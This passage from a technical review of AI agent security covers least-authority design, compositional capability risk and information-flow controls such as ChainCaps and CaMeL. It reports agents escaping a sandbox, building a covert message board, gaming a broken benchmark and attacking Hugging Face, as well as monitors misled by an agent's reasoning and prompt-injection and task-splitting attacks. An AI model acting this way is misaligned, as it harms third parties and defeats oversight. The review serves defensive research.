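| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

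The last column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it could not work out how to carry out the attack. In one example, Mythos 5 abandoned an attempt because it couldn't get an email account or register with a code-sharing site. Like a missing grant, these obstacles stop an agent whether or not it would refuse the plan. But they do so only by accident, and a more skilled model may get past them.

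Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did much better, but Järviniemi and colleagues are cautious about this improvement. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment and may have behaved well for that reason, so the improvement may not make tight limits less urgent. GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite difficulty, because it stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated and might have acted differently if it had believed the people were real. All these tests concern cybersecurity challenges, and nobody knows how well the rates carry over to an agent that summarizes contracts.

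Mythos 5's reasoning shows why it is risky for a safeguard to rely on an agent's account of itself. It often argued that the maintainer was simulated, on evidence that didn't support the conclusion. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Every error that the researchers classed as clear favored continuing the attack. They think a monitor that reads a model's reasoning could accept such excuses, and report that Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason. A reference monitor that compares an address with a list doesn't take the agent's reasons into account.

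### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

The incident at OpenAI in the same month was much larger and involved excessive authority and a broken boundary. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had its own sandbox and was meant to have no contact with the others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files to an improvised message board. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

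Many of these agents had a task that a fault in the benchmark made impossible, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They quickly worked out the expected answers but mistakenly assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. Most joined the attack to learn how the scoring worked. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that some agents recognized the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that most of the activity came from an unreleased internal model and roughly 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol.

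The agents all installed software packages through one internal service, and METR found that they could communicate by leaving messages there, using only the minimal permissions needed to install a package. As METR understands it, its makers had not designed the service to isolate users from each other.

The agents left the sandbox by exploiting a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same service, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. They then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine, according to OpenAI's account as reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

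METR's findings cover the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 very long transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their remit did not include the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the damage, so the evidence for the flaw and the breach comes from OpenAI's own report.

Bhushan calls AISI's incident an authority failure and OpenAI's a containment failure. That is right about how the agents reached Hugging Face, but it leaves out the message board, which the agents built using only access they already had. The board was important to what followed, since METR found that agents working together reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

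Axios reports that two other companies, Anthropic and Meta, disclosed in the weeks after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

### Which failures least authority would have prevented

Least authority would have prevented the AISI incident. The agents needed to reach the simulated network and download some tools, but they didn't need to be able to post on public websites or write to strangers. A network that allowed only listed connections would have blocked those posts and messages. AISI already used such controls in all its other evaluations. By October it had added them to its cyber tests, along with live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). But restricting the network makes a test a less accurate guide to what a human attacker could do with the model.

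If AISI adopted the obvious restriction, letting agents download packages from one approved service and do nothing else online, the agents might still be able to communicate through that service. OpenAI's agents had a similar arrangement. In Miller's terms, each had only the permission it needed to install packages, but together they had the authority to exchange 70,000 messages. An administrator who read the list of permissions would have found nothing to remove, and would have had to ask what else a shared service lets its users do to one another. Applying least authority properly would have meant giving each agent a separate copy of the service, or one that hid each user's activity from the rest.

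No grant could have prevented the escape, because the agents got out through a flaw in the software that was supposed to contain them. The tests of AGENTCAP and DelegateGuard provide no evidence about this kind of failure. Suresh and Gao assume that an attacker cannot bypass the interface between the agent and its tools, and Tran-Truong and colleagues assume that nobody compromises the machine running the monitor. Those are normal assumptions for testing an access rule, and the lawyer's contract clause would be unlikely to violate them, but an agent that can find unknown flaws in ordinary software may well violate them. Greater ability doesn't let an agent reach more while the boundary holds, but it can help the agent break the boundary.

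Narrow authority can still reduce the damage from such a flaw. An agent that can reach one small service has less software to search for mistakes than an agent that can reach fifty. The service's own authority also matters, because an agent that takes control of the service can use all its connections. For example, an agent gains less by taking over a package service that can contact only a fixed set of suppliers than one with open internet access.

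The same applies to credentials. Greenblatt reports that one of the agents found credentials for Hugging Face before the attack spread. If a credential works for anyone who has a copy, an agent only has to find it to use it. Under a scheme like Niyikiza's, the agent would also have needed the rightful holder's private key, although an agent with full control of the holder's machine could probably have used that key too.

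OpenAI had some warning. It reported that agents were already using the package service to communicate in May, and that they compromised it and caused an outage in early July. According to Axios, the company acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. If it had given each agent a separate copy of the service after May, the agents could not have pooled their work through it in July, but each copy would still have contained the flaw.

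## Can tools that are safe one by one be dangerous together?

OpenAI's agents built their message board from permissions that looked harmless when each agent was considered separately. People usually review tools one at a time too. They approve a file reader, a mail tool or a specialist model by itself, and an orchestrator later uses several of them in one task.

The parts of a system can pool their permissions, so that together they are allowed to do something that no part could do alone. They can also pool their abilities, so that together they can work out or produce something that no single part was both able and willing to. Permission checks can catch much of the danger from pooled permissions, but very little of the danger from pooled abilities.

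### A danger that needs two things at once

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) puts the problem in mathematical form. The paper models an AI system as a set of abilities (which it calls "capabilities"), such as searching for flights, and a set of rules for combining them. A rule S → T means that a system with every ability in the set S also gains the abilities in T. In the paper's example of booking a trip, a system can find the best combined price if it knows the user's profile and can search for both flights and hotels, but not if any of the three is missing.

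Mathematicians call this structure a directed hypergraph. Its arrows can each start from several points at once, rather than from only one as in an ordinary graph, and an arrow takes effect only if all its starting points are present.

The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything a system can eventually reach if it starts with A. A program computes it as follows:

1. Start with the abilities in A.
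2. Find every rule S → T for which the system already has all of S, and add T.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

Let F be the set of abilities the designer forbids. A starting set A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing in F. Spera's central example has three abilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which only f is forbidden, and one rule, {u₁, u₂} → {f}.

| Starting set | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
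| {u₁} | {u₁} | Yes |
| {u₂} | {u₂} | Yes |
| {u₁, u₂} | {u₁, u₂, f} | No |

Two safe sets can therefore have an unsafe union, which is Spera's theorem. The same mathematics applies to permissions. In the contract case, u₁ could stand for reading the contract, u₂ for sending text to an outside address, and f for leaking the contract.

A graph with arrows only between single abilities cannot represent this example. An arrow from u to v means that u alone is enough for v. Since u₁ alone does not lead to f, no path can run from u₁ to f, and the same is true of u₂. Every path starts at a single point, so a system that has both abilities still has no path to f. In any graph of this kind, cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B), so the union of two safe sets is always safe. Adding an arrow from u₁ to f to show the danger would wrongly mark u₁ as unsafe by itself. Spera acknowledges that an analyst could add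 an artificial point for "u₁ and u₂ together". But that point would require both inputs, so it would itself be a joint rule.

### How much the theorem proves

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old and simple. Logicians call rules of this form Horn clauses, and in 1976 Maarten van Emden and Robert Kowalski described how they behave. In a follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), Spera shows that the whole framework is equivalent to a small part of Datalog, an existing language for querying databases. Security researchers have also known for decades that guarantees can fail when systems are joined. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1988 result by McCullough, who showed that two systems can each satisfy a standard guarantee against leaks but violate it when connected.

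Spera argues that better design of individual components cannot fix the problem. This is true if reviewers only check whether each component can reach something forbidden by itself, but a stricter check can work. Reviewers could list the smallest unsafe combinations of capabilities, choose one capability from each, and ban it from every component. For example, if no component may send text outside the firm, no collection of them can leak a contract by email. The firm then has to do without outside email, and the reviewers have to know the dangerous combinations in advance.

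Two of Spera's further claims are wrong. One is that deciding whether a given set is a smallest unsafe combination is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. But a program can do this efficiently by computing the closure of the set, then computing it again with each ability left out in turn. The set qualifies if it is unsafe and all the reduced sets are safe. For ten abilities, this takes eleven quick calculations. Listing all the smallest unsafe combinations can be hard, because there may be so many. If a forbidden result needs one ability from each of 20 interchangeable pairs, 40 abilities produce 2²⁰ such combinations, or about a million.

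The other claim is that abilities have diminishing returns, a property that mathematicians call submodularity. Spera defines the gain from adding a set B to a starting set A as

g(B) = |cl(A ∪ B)| − |cl(A)|

and claims that an ability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. This fails on the three-element example. If A is empty, then g({u₁}) = 1, g({u₂}) = 1 and g({u₁, u₂}) = 3. So u₂ adds one ability by itself but two after u₁. The definition covers this case, and any results that Spera derives from the claim lose their support. Tools that combine can have increasing returns, so a harmless-looking tenth tool may open up more than the first nine did. Someone who reviews a new tool therefore needs to know what the agent already has.

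Spera also looked for joint rules in practice, using 900 sequences of tool calls from two public collections. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed several earlier results together. The share was 47.4% in the collection where an automatic method identified these dependencies and 36.5% in the one that came with human-checked labels. These figures measure how common such dependencies are, not how often they are dangerous. For example, booking a trip involves several joint steps, none of which is forbidden.

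### Risky pairs in a public registry

Wang and colleagues looked for dangerous pairs among 1,520 add-ons for AI agents, collected from a public registry called ClawHub. Each add-on, called a skill, is a bundle of instructions and scripts that a user installs so that an agent can do something new, such as manage notes. The researchers' system, SkillReact, scans each add-on for eight kinds of access, including reading files, sending data over the network, using credentials and starting programs. It then looks for ten dangerous combinations. For example, an add-on that can read files and send data out could leak the files.

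By this test, 869 of the add-ons were risky by themselves. The other 651 passed, which means only that none of them matched a risky combination on its own. They form 211,575 pairs, and the scanner flagged 47,075 (22.25%) of them. In 72% of the flagged pairs, one add-on could read files and the other could send data.

The scanner overcounts because it searches for text patterns in documentation as well as code, so a sentence that only mentions uploading data can count as network access. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues sampled 200 hits, each made up of one pair and one combination it matched. Two language models judged every sampled hit, then a person who could see their verdicts made the final decision. After weighting for how common each combination was, Wang and colleagues estimate that 18.2% of the hits were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). If the same share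 applies to whole pairs, about 4% of all pairs are risky.

This estimate depends on a few judgments. The combination of reading files and sending data accounts for 43% of all hits, and the auditor accepted only 2 of the 20 sampled hits of this kind. Accepting one more would have raised the overall estimate by about two percentage points. The auditor also never overruled the two models when they agreed, which could mean that the models were right or that their verdicts influenced the auditor.

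Even 4% would matter to someone who installs many add-ons. Twenty add-ons form 190 pairs, so a random 20 from the group that passed would contain about eight risky pairs on average. Users may well combine file access with network access more often than random selection would, because many useful jobs need both.

Wang and colleagues assume that all the add-ons share one environment, in which the agent can use any add-on's access, a form of ambient authority. If each add-on ran with its own narrow permissions, one's file access and another's network access could combine only through the agent connecting them, and a monitor could check what passed between the add-ons.

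SkillReact's checker can pool the access of every add-on a user has installed and look for the ten known combinations in less than a millisecond, however many add-ons there are. Deciding what to do with the warnings is harder. The lawyer's agent has to read a contract and send a brief, so it would trigger a warning every time. More than half of the add-ons in the registry would trigger one on their own. Users who see that many warnings will probably start to ignore them.

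### Whether the combination causes the harm

An agent with dangerous access may never misuse it. Wang and colleagues tested whether a risky pair of add-ons makes misuse more likely. They explicitly asked six models to download and run a program, as malware installers do, and varied only the add-ons in the models' instructions. They ran each condition 18 times.

| Add-ons installed | Times the models complied |
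|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| Only one member of the risky pair | 12 of 18 |
| Only the other member | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

The models complied most often with no add-ons, so the risky pair in the last row probably didn't cause the compliance. The likely cause is the request itself, together with each model's willingness to obey it. It isn't clear why add-ons reduced compliance, but the extra text may have distracted the models.

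Models varied widely in their willingness to comply. In a separate test with working tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued commands to download and run the program in all nine trials. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

The control doesn't test whether the pair gives an agent access that it would otherwise lack, because Wang and colleagues gave the models no tools and recorded whether they agreed in their replies. A model without any add-ons can agree to download a program, but an agent with no network access cannot download it. The control is still good evidence that the pair did not make the models more willing.

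Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested tasks for which the agent did need both add-ons. In each of 150 simulated cases, one add-on could only find things, such as devices or accounts, and another could only act on them. They counted an attack as successful if the agent used the second add-on to do something harmful to a target it had found with the first. When the agent had only one add-on, the average success rate was 0% or 1.4%, depending on which one it had. With both, the rate was 33.6%, even though the request did not tell the agent to chain them. Telling it to raised the rate only to 35.9%.

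The rates for single add-ons are low largely by definition, since a success requires both finding a target and acting on it. The more informative result is that agents often made the connection themselves, though this again depended on the model. The rate with both add-ons was 0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.4% for GPT-5.4, 48.1% for GPT-5.5 and 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5.4, so upgrading the model could make the same add-ons much more dangerous.

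Xie and colleagues found an even larger effect from an add-on that gave the agent no additional access. They asked five models to install something harmful. On average, the models complied in 1.1% of trials without any endorsement and in 83.9% when an add-on for security reviews had first approved the installation. The rate rose from 0% to 100% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0% to 25% for Opus 4.6. A scanner that pools permissions would find nothing to flag in the review add-on, because it contributes only an opinion. In Miller's terms, the add-on has considerable authority over what the agent installs, even though it has no permission to install anything itself.

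### Combinations of three

Dangerous combinations can also arise by accident. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that update their own memory, instructions and tools as they gain experience. In its opening example, one update adds Bob to a group that may use any bank account the agent knows about, and another adds a new account to the agent's memory. Each update is harmless by itself, but together they let Bob use the new account.

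One study tested pairs of updates to an agent on three benchmarks, using one model, Qwen3-32B, and updates that no attacker had tampered with. It kept only the 1,411 pairs in which the original agent was safe and each update alone left it safe and still useful. In 43 of these pairs (3%), the agent did something unsafe after both updates. The failure rate was 14% in AgentDojo's banking tasks but only 1.5% on the largest benchmark, so the overall rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

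They then tested 716 sets of three updates in which every single update and every pair was safe. In 18 of them, the agent became unsafe only after all three updates. Testing every pair is not enough, and testing every larger combination soon becomes impractical. The 651 add-ons that passed SkillReact's scan form about 212,000 pairs but almost 46 million sets of three. A checker that pools permissions avoids having to test each combination because it examines the whole set at once, but it finds only the combinations on its list, so researchers have to test behaviour to discover the others.

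### One model's skill and another's willingness

With pooled permissions, a reviewer can at least see what each part may do. Models can also combine their abilities without any change in permissions. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) demonstrated this with models that are now long out of date. In the paper's scenario, a person with a harmful goal has access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak model that accepts them but lacks the skill. Many harmful tasks have a difficult part that is innocent by itself and a harmful part that is easy, so the person can give the difficult part to the strong model and the harmful part to the weak one.

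One of their tests used 300 examples of a harmful coding task. Claude 3 Opus, the strong model, succeeded in none of them because it refused. Llama 2 70B, the weak model, succeeded in 2.0%, or 3.3% when it did both parts of the divided task itself. Together the two models succeeded in 42.7%, so dividing the task was not enough, and the person needed both models. In Spera's example, u₁ corresponds to skill and u₂ to willingness, and neither model had both.

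The size of the effect depended mainly on the weak model. Replacing Claude 3 Opus with the smallest Claude 3 model reduced the success rate only to 39.0%, but replacing Llama 2 70B with the smallest Llama 2 model reduced it to about 10%. Some weak models also succeeded more often without help. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded in 25.3% of cases by itself and 31.3% with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 judged all the results, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a rise from 3% to 43% is too large to be explained by errors in judging.

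In this experiment, Claude 3 Opus received an ordinary programming question and gave a good answer. Better training to refuse harmful requests would not have helped, because the request was not harmful. A monitor that checked the model's permissions would have found no violation either. The company that runs the strong model may never see the harmful part, since the person can run the weak model on a private computer.

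Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should test combinations of models, and keep testing after release, because any new model could be dangerous in combination with an older one. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) continued this work by measuring how much a guarded strong model adds to what a weak model can do alone. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) extends the argument to everything developers add to a model after training, including tools and orchestration. According to the paper, most such systems do not go meaningfully beyond what the best models can do, but some do, often at low cost, and once people know how to build one, the design spreads freely. Rules that apply only to individual models would not cover these added capabilities.

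### General agents with specialist scientific tools

Biology offers a current example of an orchestrator that gains ability from specialized AI models. Researchers have built many of these for narrow tasks, such as predicting the shape of a protein. These models can help develop medicines, but some could also help someone design something dangerous. Until recently, using them took considerable expertise, which a general agent may now be able to supply.

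*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that agents combined with biological tools may have abilities that are not apparent when evaluators test either alone. It distinguishes between making existing abilities available to less skilled people and giving experts new ones. It recommends testing agents and biological tools together.

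Such testing has only just begun. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a report from the research organization RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when they had to choose tools for a realistic scenario. They could operate the two tools in the study, but not reliably. Giving them more biological information did not consistently help, and many failures came from mishandled data. This suggests their weakness was at least partly in routine computer work, where agents have been improving quickly.

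Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, tested 15 models on eight steps of a protein design task that could serve good or bad ends. Seven refused every step. Of the rest, only Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score at least once on every step. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating how often a model would complete all eight steps by multiplying its success rates on each, which gives about 3% for Gemini 3 Pro. This assumes that success on one step doesn't affect the chance of success on the next, and in the tests each step began with correct answers to the earlier ones. All 15 models date from 2025, so current models could probably do better if they did not refuse.

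Neither study shows how much of the ability comes from the combination, because neither compares the same agent with and without the specialist tools. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) similarly objects that earlier biosecurity evaluations fail to capture how much tools add to what a model can do, because they typically either test only whether the model has dangerous knowledge or let it use tools only at minor stages of a task.

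A developer can respond by not connecting a general agent to the most dangerous specialized tools, or by requiring a person to approve each use. This limits what the agent can do as well as what it is allowed to do, but only if it has no substitute for those tools. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents may reproduce some functions of restricted tools from published research and open software, or restore abilities that a tool's makers deliberately removed. It also says that safeguards built into a single tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may bypass or disable them.

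### What a model can work out from permitted answers

A permission check controls which questions an agent may ask, but it cannot limit what the agent infers from the answers. Suppose the law firm lets its contract agent use a billing specialist that reports total fees but never the fees of a single client. The agent asks for the total for all twelve clients ($940,000), then for the total for every client except Acme ($815,000). By subtracting, it learns that Acme paid $125,000 without ever opening Acme's record. The monitor allowed both requests because the grant covers totals.

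In Spera's terms, the two totals are u₁ and u₂, Acme's fee is f, and the joint rule is subtraction. That rule comes from the model and does not appear in any tool or grant. An engineer can find many of the rules for pooled permissions by studying how the software is connected, but nobody can list all the rules for pooled abilities, because they depend on the model's knowledge and reasoning ability. A better model brings new rules, so the same permitted answers may be harmless with one year's model and revealing with the next, even if nobody has changed a grant. The model can also combine the answers with facts it learned in training, which no grant covers.

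Restricting the specialist to very short answers does not protect a secret if the agent can ask many questions. Suppose a negotiation specialist will say only whether a proposed price is within the client's confidential limit. Each answer can halve the range of possible limits, so 20 answers are enough to pick out one value from about a million. A cap on the number of questions would help. With a cap of three, for example, an eighth of the range would remain. INTENTCAP's leases can include such a cap, but Niyikiza's tokens cannot. The cap also has to apply to the combined questions from every agent and task that touches the same secret, or several agents could pool their answers. Counting questions is much less useful for specialists that reply in full sentences, because one reply can reveal more than 20 yes-or-no answers.

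Permissions still affect what an agent can do with its conclusions. If the contract agent works out Acme's fee but can write only to a lawyer who is entitled to know it, little harm follows. A developer could also apply the restrictions on data to any conclusions drawn from it, which requires tracking the data from one tool to the next. Neither measure would have stopped the misuse that Jones and colleagues studied, because the person who asked the questions intended harm and was also the legitimate recipient of every answer.

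## Can a limit follow data through a whole chain of tools?

Suppose an agent is writing a note on pay for a company's managers. It reads the salary file, fetches published industry figures from the web, summarizes the two together and emails the summary to a staff mailing list. The company allows each step, but never meant salary data to reach the list. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to illustrate what it calls permission laundering, in which restricted data gets out through a series of permitted steps. Checking each call separately doesn't catch it, because the last call only sends an email, which the agent is allowed to do.

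A blunt remedy is to stop the agent from holding both permissions at once. A more precise remedy is to attach the limit to the salary data, so that it also applies to anything the agent makes from that data.

### Banning combinations of permissions

AGENTCAP, which issues a signed token for each tool call, takes the blunt approach of banning certain combinations of permissions within a session. The policy writer sorts permissions into groups and lists the groups that can't be combined. When an agent requests a token, the policy engine checks what the agent already holds and refuses if the new token would complete a banned combination. An agent therefore can't get access to both the salaries and outside mail in the same session, whichever it requests first.

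The bans are explicit, so a program can check the whole policy before anyone deploys it. A policy with n permissions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to classify. Suresh and Gao ran this check on a customer-service policy with eight permissions, which form 28 pairs. The policy banned six pairs, and none of the other 22 joined sensitive data to an external channel. The check also found a permission to delete customers that no agent could obtain, because the policy's bans conflicted with its prerequisites. A banking policy with 11 permissions had 55 pairs and nine bans, and all six of its intended workflows remained possible.

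Some dangers arise only when an agent has three permissions at once, as with the triples of updates that Zhang and colleagues found. AGENTCAP handles a ban on three groups by banning every pair among them. This is safe but can forbid too much. To stop an agent from combining employees' names, their salaries and outside mail, the policy would also have to stop it from combining names with salaries, which a payroll agent has to do.

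The developer also has to make sure a ban lasts as long as the data does. A token for reading a file may expire after 30 seconds, but the model still has the figures in its working text. A ban also doesn't help when the job needs both permissions, as when the lawyer's agent has to read a contract and email a brief. In that case, the limit has to depend on what the agent is sending.

### A set of destinations for every value

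In ChainCaps, every value carries a budget, which is the set of sinks it may still reach. The system runs as a proxy between the agent and its tools, and neither of them has to change. Each tool has a manifest, a file that tells the proxy how far data from that tool may travel, which sinks the tool can use, and what limit applies to its output. When tool t makes a new value y out of the values x₁ to xₖ, the proxy computes

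B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

where B is a value's budget and Pass(t) is the tool's limit on its output. The salary task might have these sets:

| Item | Sinks |
|---|---|
| Salary file | {screen, finance folder} |
| Industry figures | {screen, finance folder, staff list, public website} |
| Summarizer's limit on its output | {screen, finance folder, staff list} |
| Summary of both sources | {screen, finance folder} |

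The last row is the intersection of the other three. Before a tool uses a sink, the proxy checks that the sink is in the budget of every value that went into the call. So the proxy lets the agent show the summary on the screen but blocks it from sending the summary to the staff list. A summary of the industry figures alone would keep the staff list in its budget.

No chain of tools, however long, can gain a sink this way. Let Init(o) be the budget the company gave to source o. The claim is that if o contributed to a value v, then B(v) ⊆ Init(o).

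1. If v came straight from the source, B(v) = Init(o), so the claim holds.
2. Suppose it holds for all the inputs of some tool. Any source that contributed to the output y contributed to at least one input xᵢ. Since B(y) is an intersection that includes B(xᵢ), we have B(y) ⊆ B(xᵢ) ⊆ Init(o).
3. The proxy allows a call only if its sink is in the budget of every value involved. That sink is therefore in Init(o) for every source that contributed.

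This is the induction that showed why no delegation chain can exceed the user's grant, applied to data instead of agents. It similarly assumes that the manifests are right and that all data moves where the proxy can track it. A tool that quietly sends the length of a text to a metrics service, like the one Adam and colleagues describe, would break the guarantee unless its manifest mentioned the service.

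A budget also treats a summary that lists everyone's pay the same as one that gives only the company-wide average, though the company might be willing to share the average. For such cases, ChainCaps accepts a signed token that permits one release, to one destination, of data with one particular history, so an agent can't reuse the token to send something else.

### Why everything the model has read shares one limit

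In the table, a separate tool wrote the summary, so the proxy had a record of what went into it. More often, the agent's own model reads the file and then writes the email, and nothing outside the model records which words came from where. A search of the email for exact figures would find a salary the model had copied, but not one it had rounded or a statement that the engineers earn more than the managers.

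ChainCaps therefore keeps a single budget for the model's context, which is all the text the model can currently access. This budget is the intersection of the budgets of everything the model has read. If the model reads a hundred public web pages and one salary file, the context has at most the salary file's budget, and so does whatever the model writes next. A looser rule would have to assume that some of the context did not influence the output, which the proxy cannot verify. When Jiang and colleagues removed the context budget, the share of recorded attacks that ChainCaps blocked fell by seven percentage points.

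This rule blocks many harmless actions. Once the agent has opened the salary file, it can't email the staff list about anything, even the date of the summer party. Starting a new session for each task clears the context and restores the wider budget. On a set of difficult but harmless tasks, this reduced wrongful blocking from 45% to a still high 20%.

### How well ChainCaps worked

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 82 tasks with five models, running each task three times. Of these tasks, 56 included an attack meant to get restricted data to a forbidden sink. The other 26 were ordinary work, such as writing reports and sending approved messages.

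| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with ChainCaps | Ordinary tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0% | 96% |

All five models completed every ordinary task without ChainCaps, so adding it reduced completion by at most 4%. Most of the remaining attacks either used injected instructions or moved data where the proxy couldn't track it, for instance by writing a script to run later or passing data between programs in a command shell. A proxy that tracks tool calls can't track what happens inside a shell, so a developer who relies on ChainCaps should withhold general shell access or confine the shell separately.

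These figures depend on expert manifests. In a separate test, expert manifests blocked every attack and allowed all the ordinary work. Manifests written with a checklist blocked 90.9% of attacks and also allowed all the ordinary work. Naive manifests blocked only 27.3% of attacks and stopped half of the ordinary tasks. The 90.9% and 27.3% figures match 10 and 3 out of 11, so the test may have been small, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. A company that connects dozens of outside tools would need someone to write a careful manifest for each one, and bad manifests could leave it with poor security and an agent that fails at ordinary tasks.

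### When restrictions spread through the system

Researchers call the spread of restrictions label creep. It occurs in any system of information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where the labelled data may go. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in teams of agents to measure how much a better team structure would reduce it. They generated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each and counted the calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after the agent had been exposed to it. The simulation used no language model, so the results concern the structure of the team and not the behavior of its members.

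An orchestrator makes label creep worse, because every result passes through it and leaves a label behind. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, the share of calls that were restricted was about five percentage points higher in a star-shaped team, with an orchestrator in the middle, than in a team whose members could pass results directly to whoever needed them. However, someone has to monitor the direct links, and there are 10 of them among five fully connected agents and 190 among 20. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents instead of spreading them around also helped. None of these designs eliminated label creep.

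Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced a tool call and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) does this, and removed more label creep than most of the methods it was compared with. When it supplied the labels for a rule against acting on untrusted data, none of 34 attack calls got through. With so few calls, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as about 8%. More importantly, an estimate can be wrong, so a developer who drops labels this way gets a more useful agent but loses the proof.

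### CaMeL: planning before reading

A developer can avoid much label creep by keeping restricted or untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with two models. A privileged model writes a short Python program for the task after reading the user's request and the tool descriptions, but it never reads what the tools return. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

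For the lawyer's request, the program might read the contract into a variable, have the quarantined model summarize it, and send the summary to the client's address. An interpreter runs the program line by line, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against a policy before every tool call. The hidden clause can't add a second email, because the program was complete before anyone opened the contract. The clause can still cause the quarantined model to write a misleading summary or include too much of the contract. The policy check then has to catch any forbidden disclosure.

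The program may contain branches, and the clause can influence which one the interpreter takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and shows that an attacker can use a fake button to steer such an agent into a dangerous branch of its own plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) also finds that trusted planning is not enough, and adds constraints to the branches.

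CaMeL also fails to protect an orchestrator and its specialists if each of them simply runs its own copy. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three such agents and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. They hid an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans. But the orchestrator put the summary, which contained the hidden instruction, into its request to the notification agent, whose privileged model treats any request as coming from its user. That model followed the instruction by adding the email to its program.

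Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's privileged model reads only the message, and the interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. The summary therefore has to be sent as a variable, with its history attached. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo in which an orchestrator shares the work with specialists. Across five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL.

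The protection also prevents a good deal of useful work. In the table below, *AssetOpsBench* is a set of industrial maintenance tasks, and *MultiAgentDojo* is the adapted AgentDojo. All figures are for tasks without an attack.

| Benchmark and model | Completed without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssetOpsBench, GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| AssetOpsBench, Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
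| MultiAgentDojo, GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| MultiAgentDojo, Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| MultiAgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |

Fable 5 refused more than half of the MultiAgentDojo tasks, perhaps because they looked like a security test, so its figures there cover only the 45 it accepted. Most failures happened because the privileged model had to commit to a plan before it knew what the tools would return. Stronger models anticipate more possibilities, which is probably why they lose less. Still, GPT-5.5 lost about 21 percentage points on MultiAgentDojo with CaMeL, though it had resisted every attack there without it. In return, a developer gets protection against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

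These tests also ran without any policies on data, so they measure only whether an attacker could change the sequence of actions. Adding rules about who may read what would probably block some additional legitimate work. The interpreter can also treat a value as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it, which is a known gap.

### Fides: reading at the cost of authority

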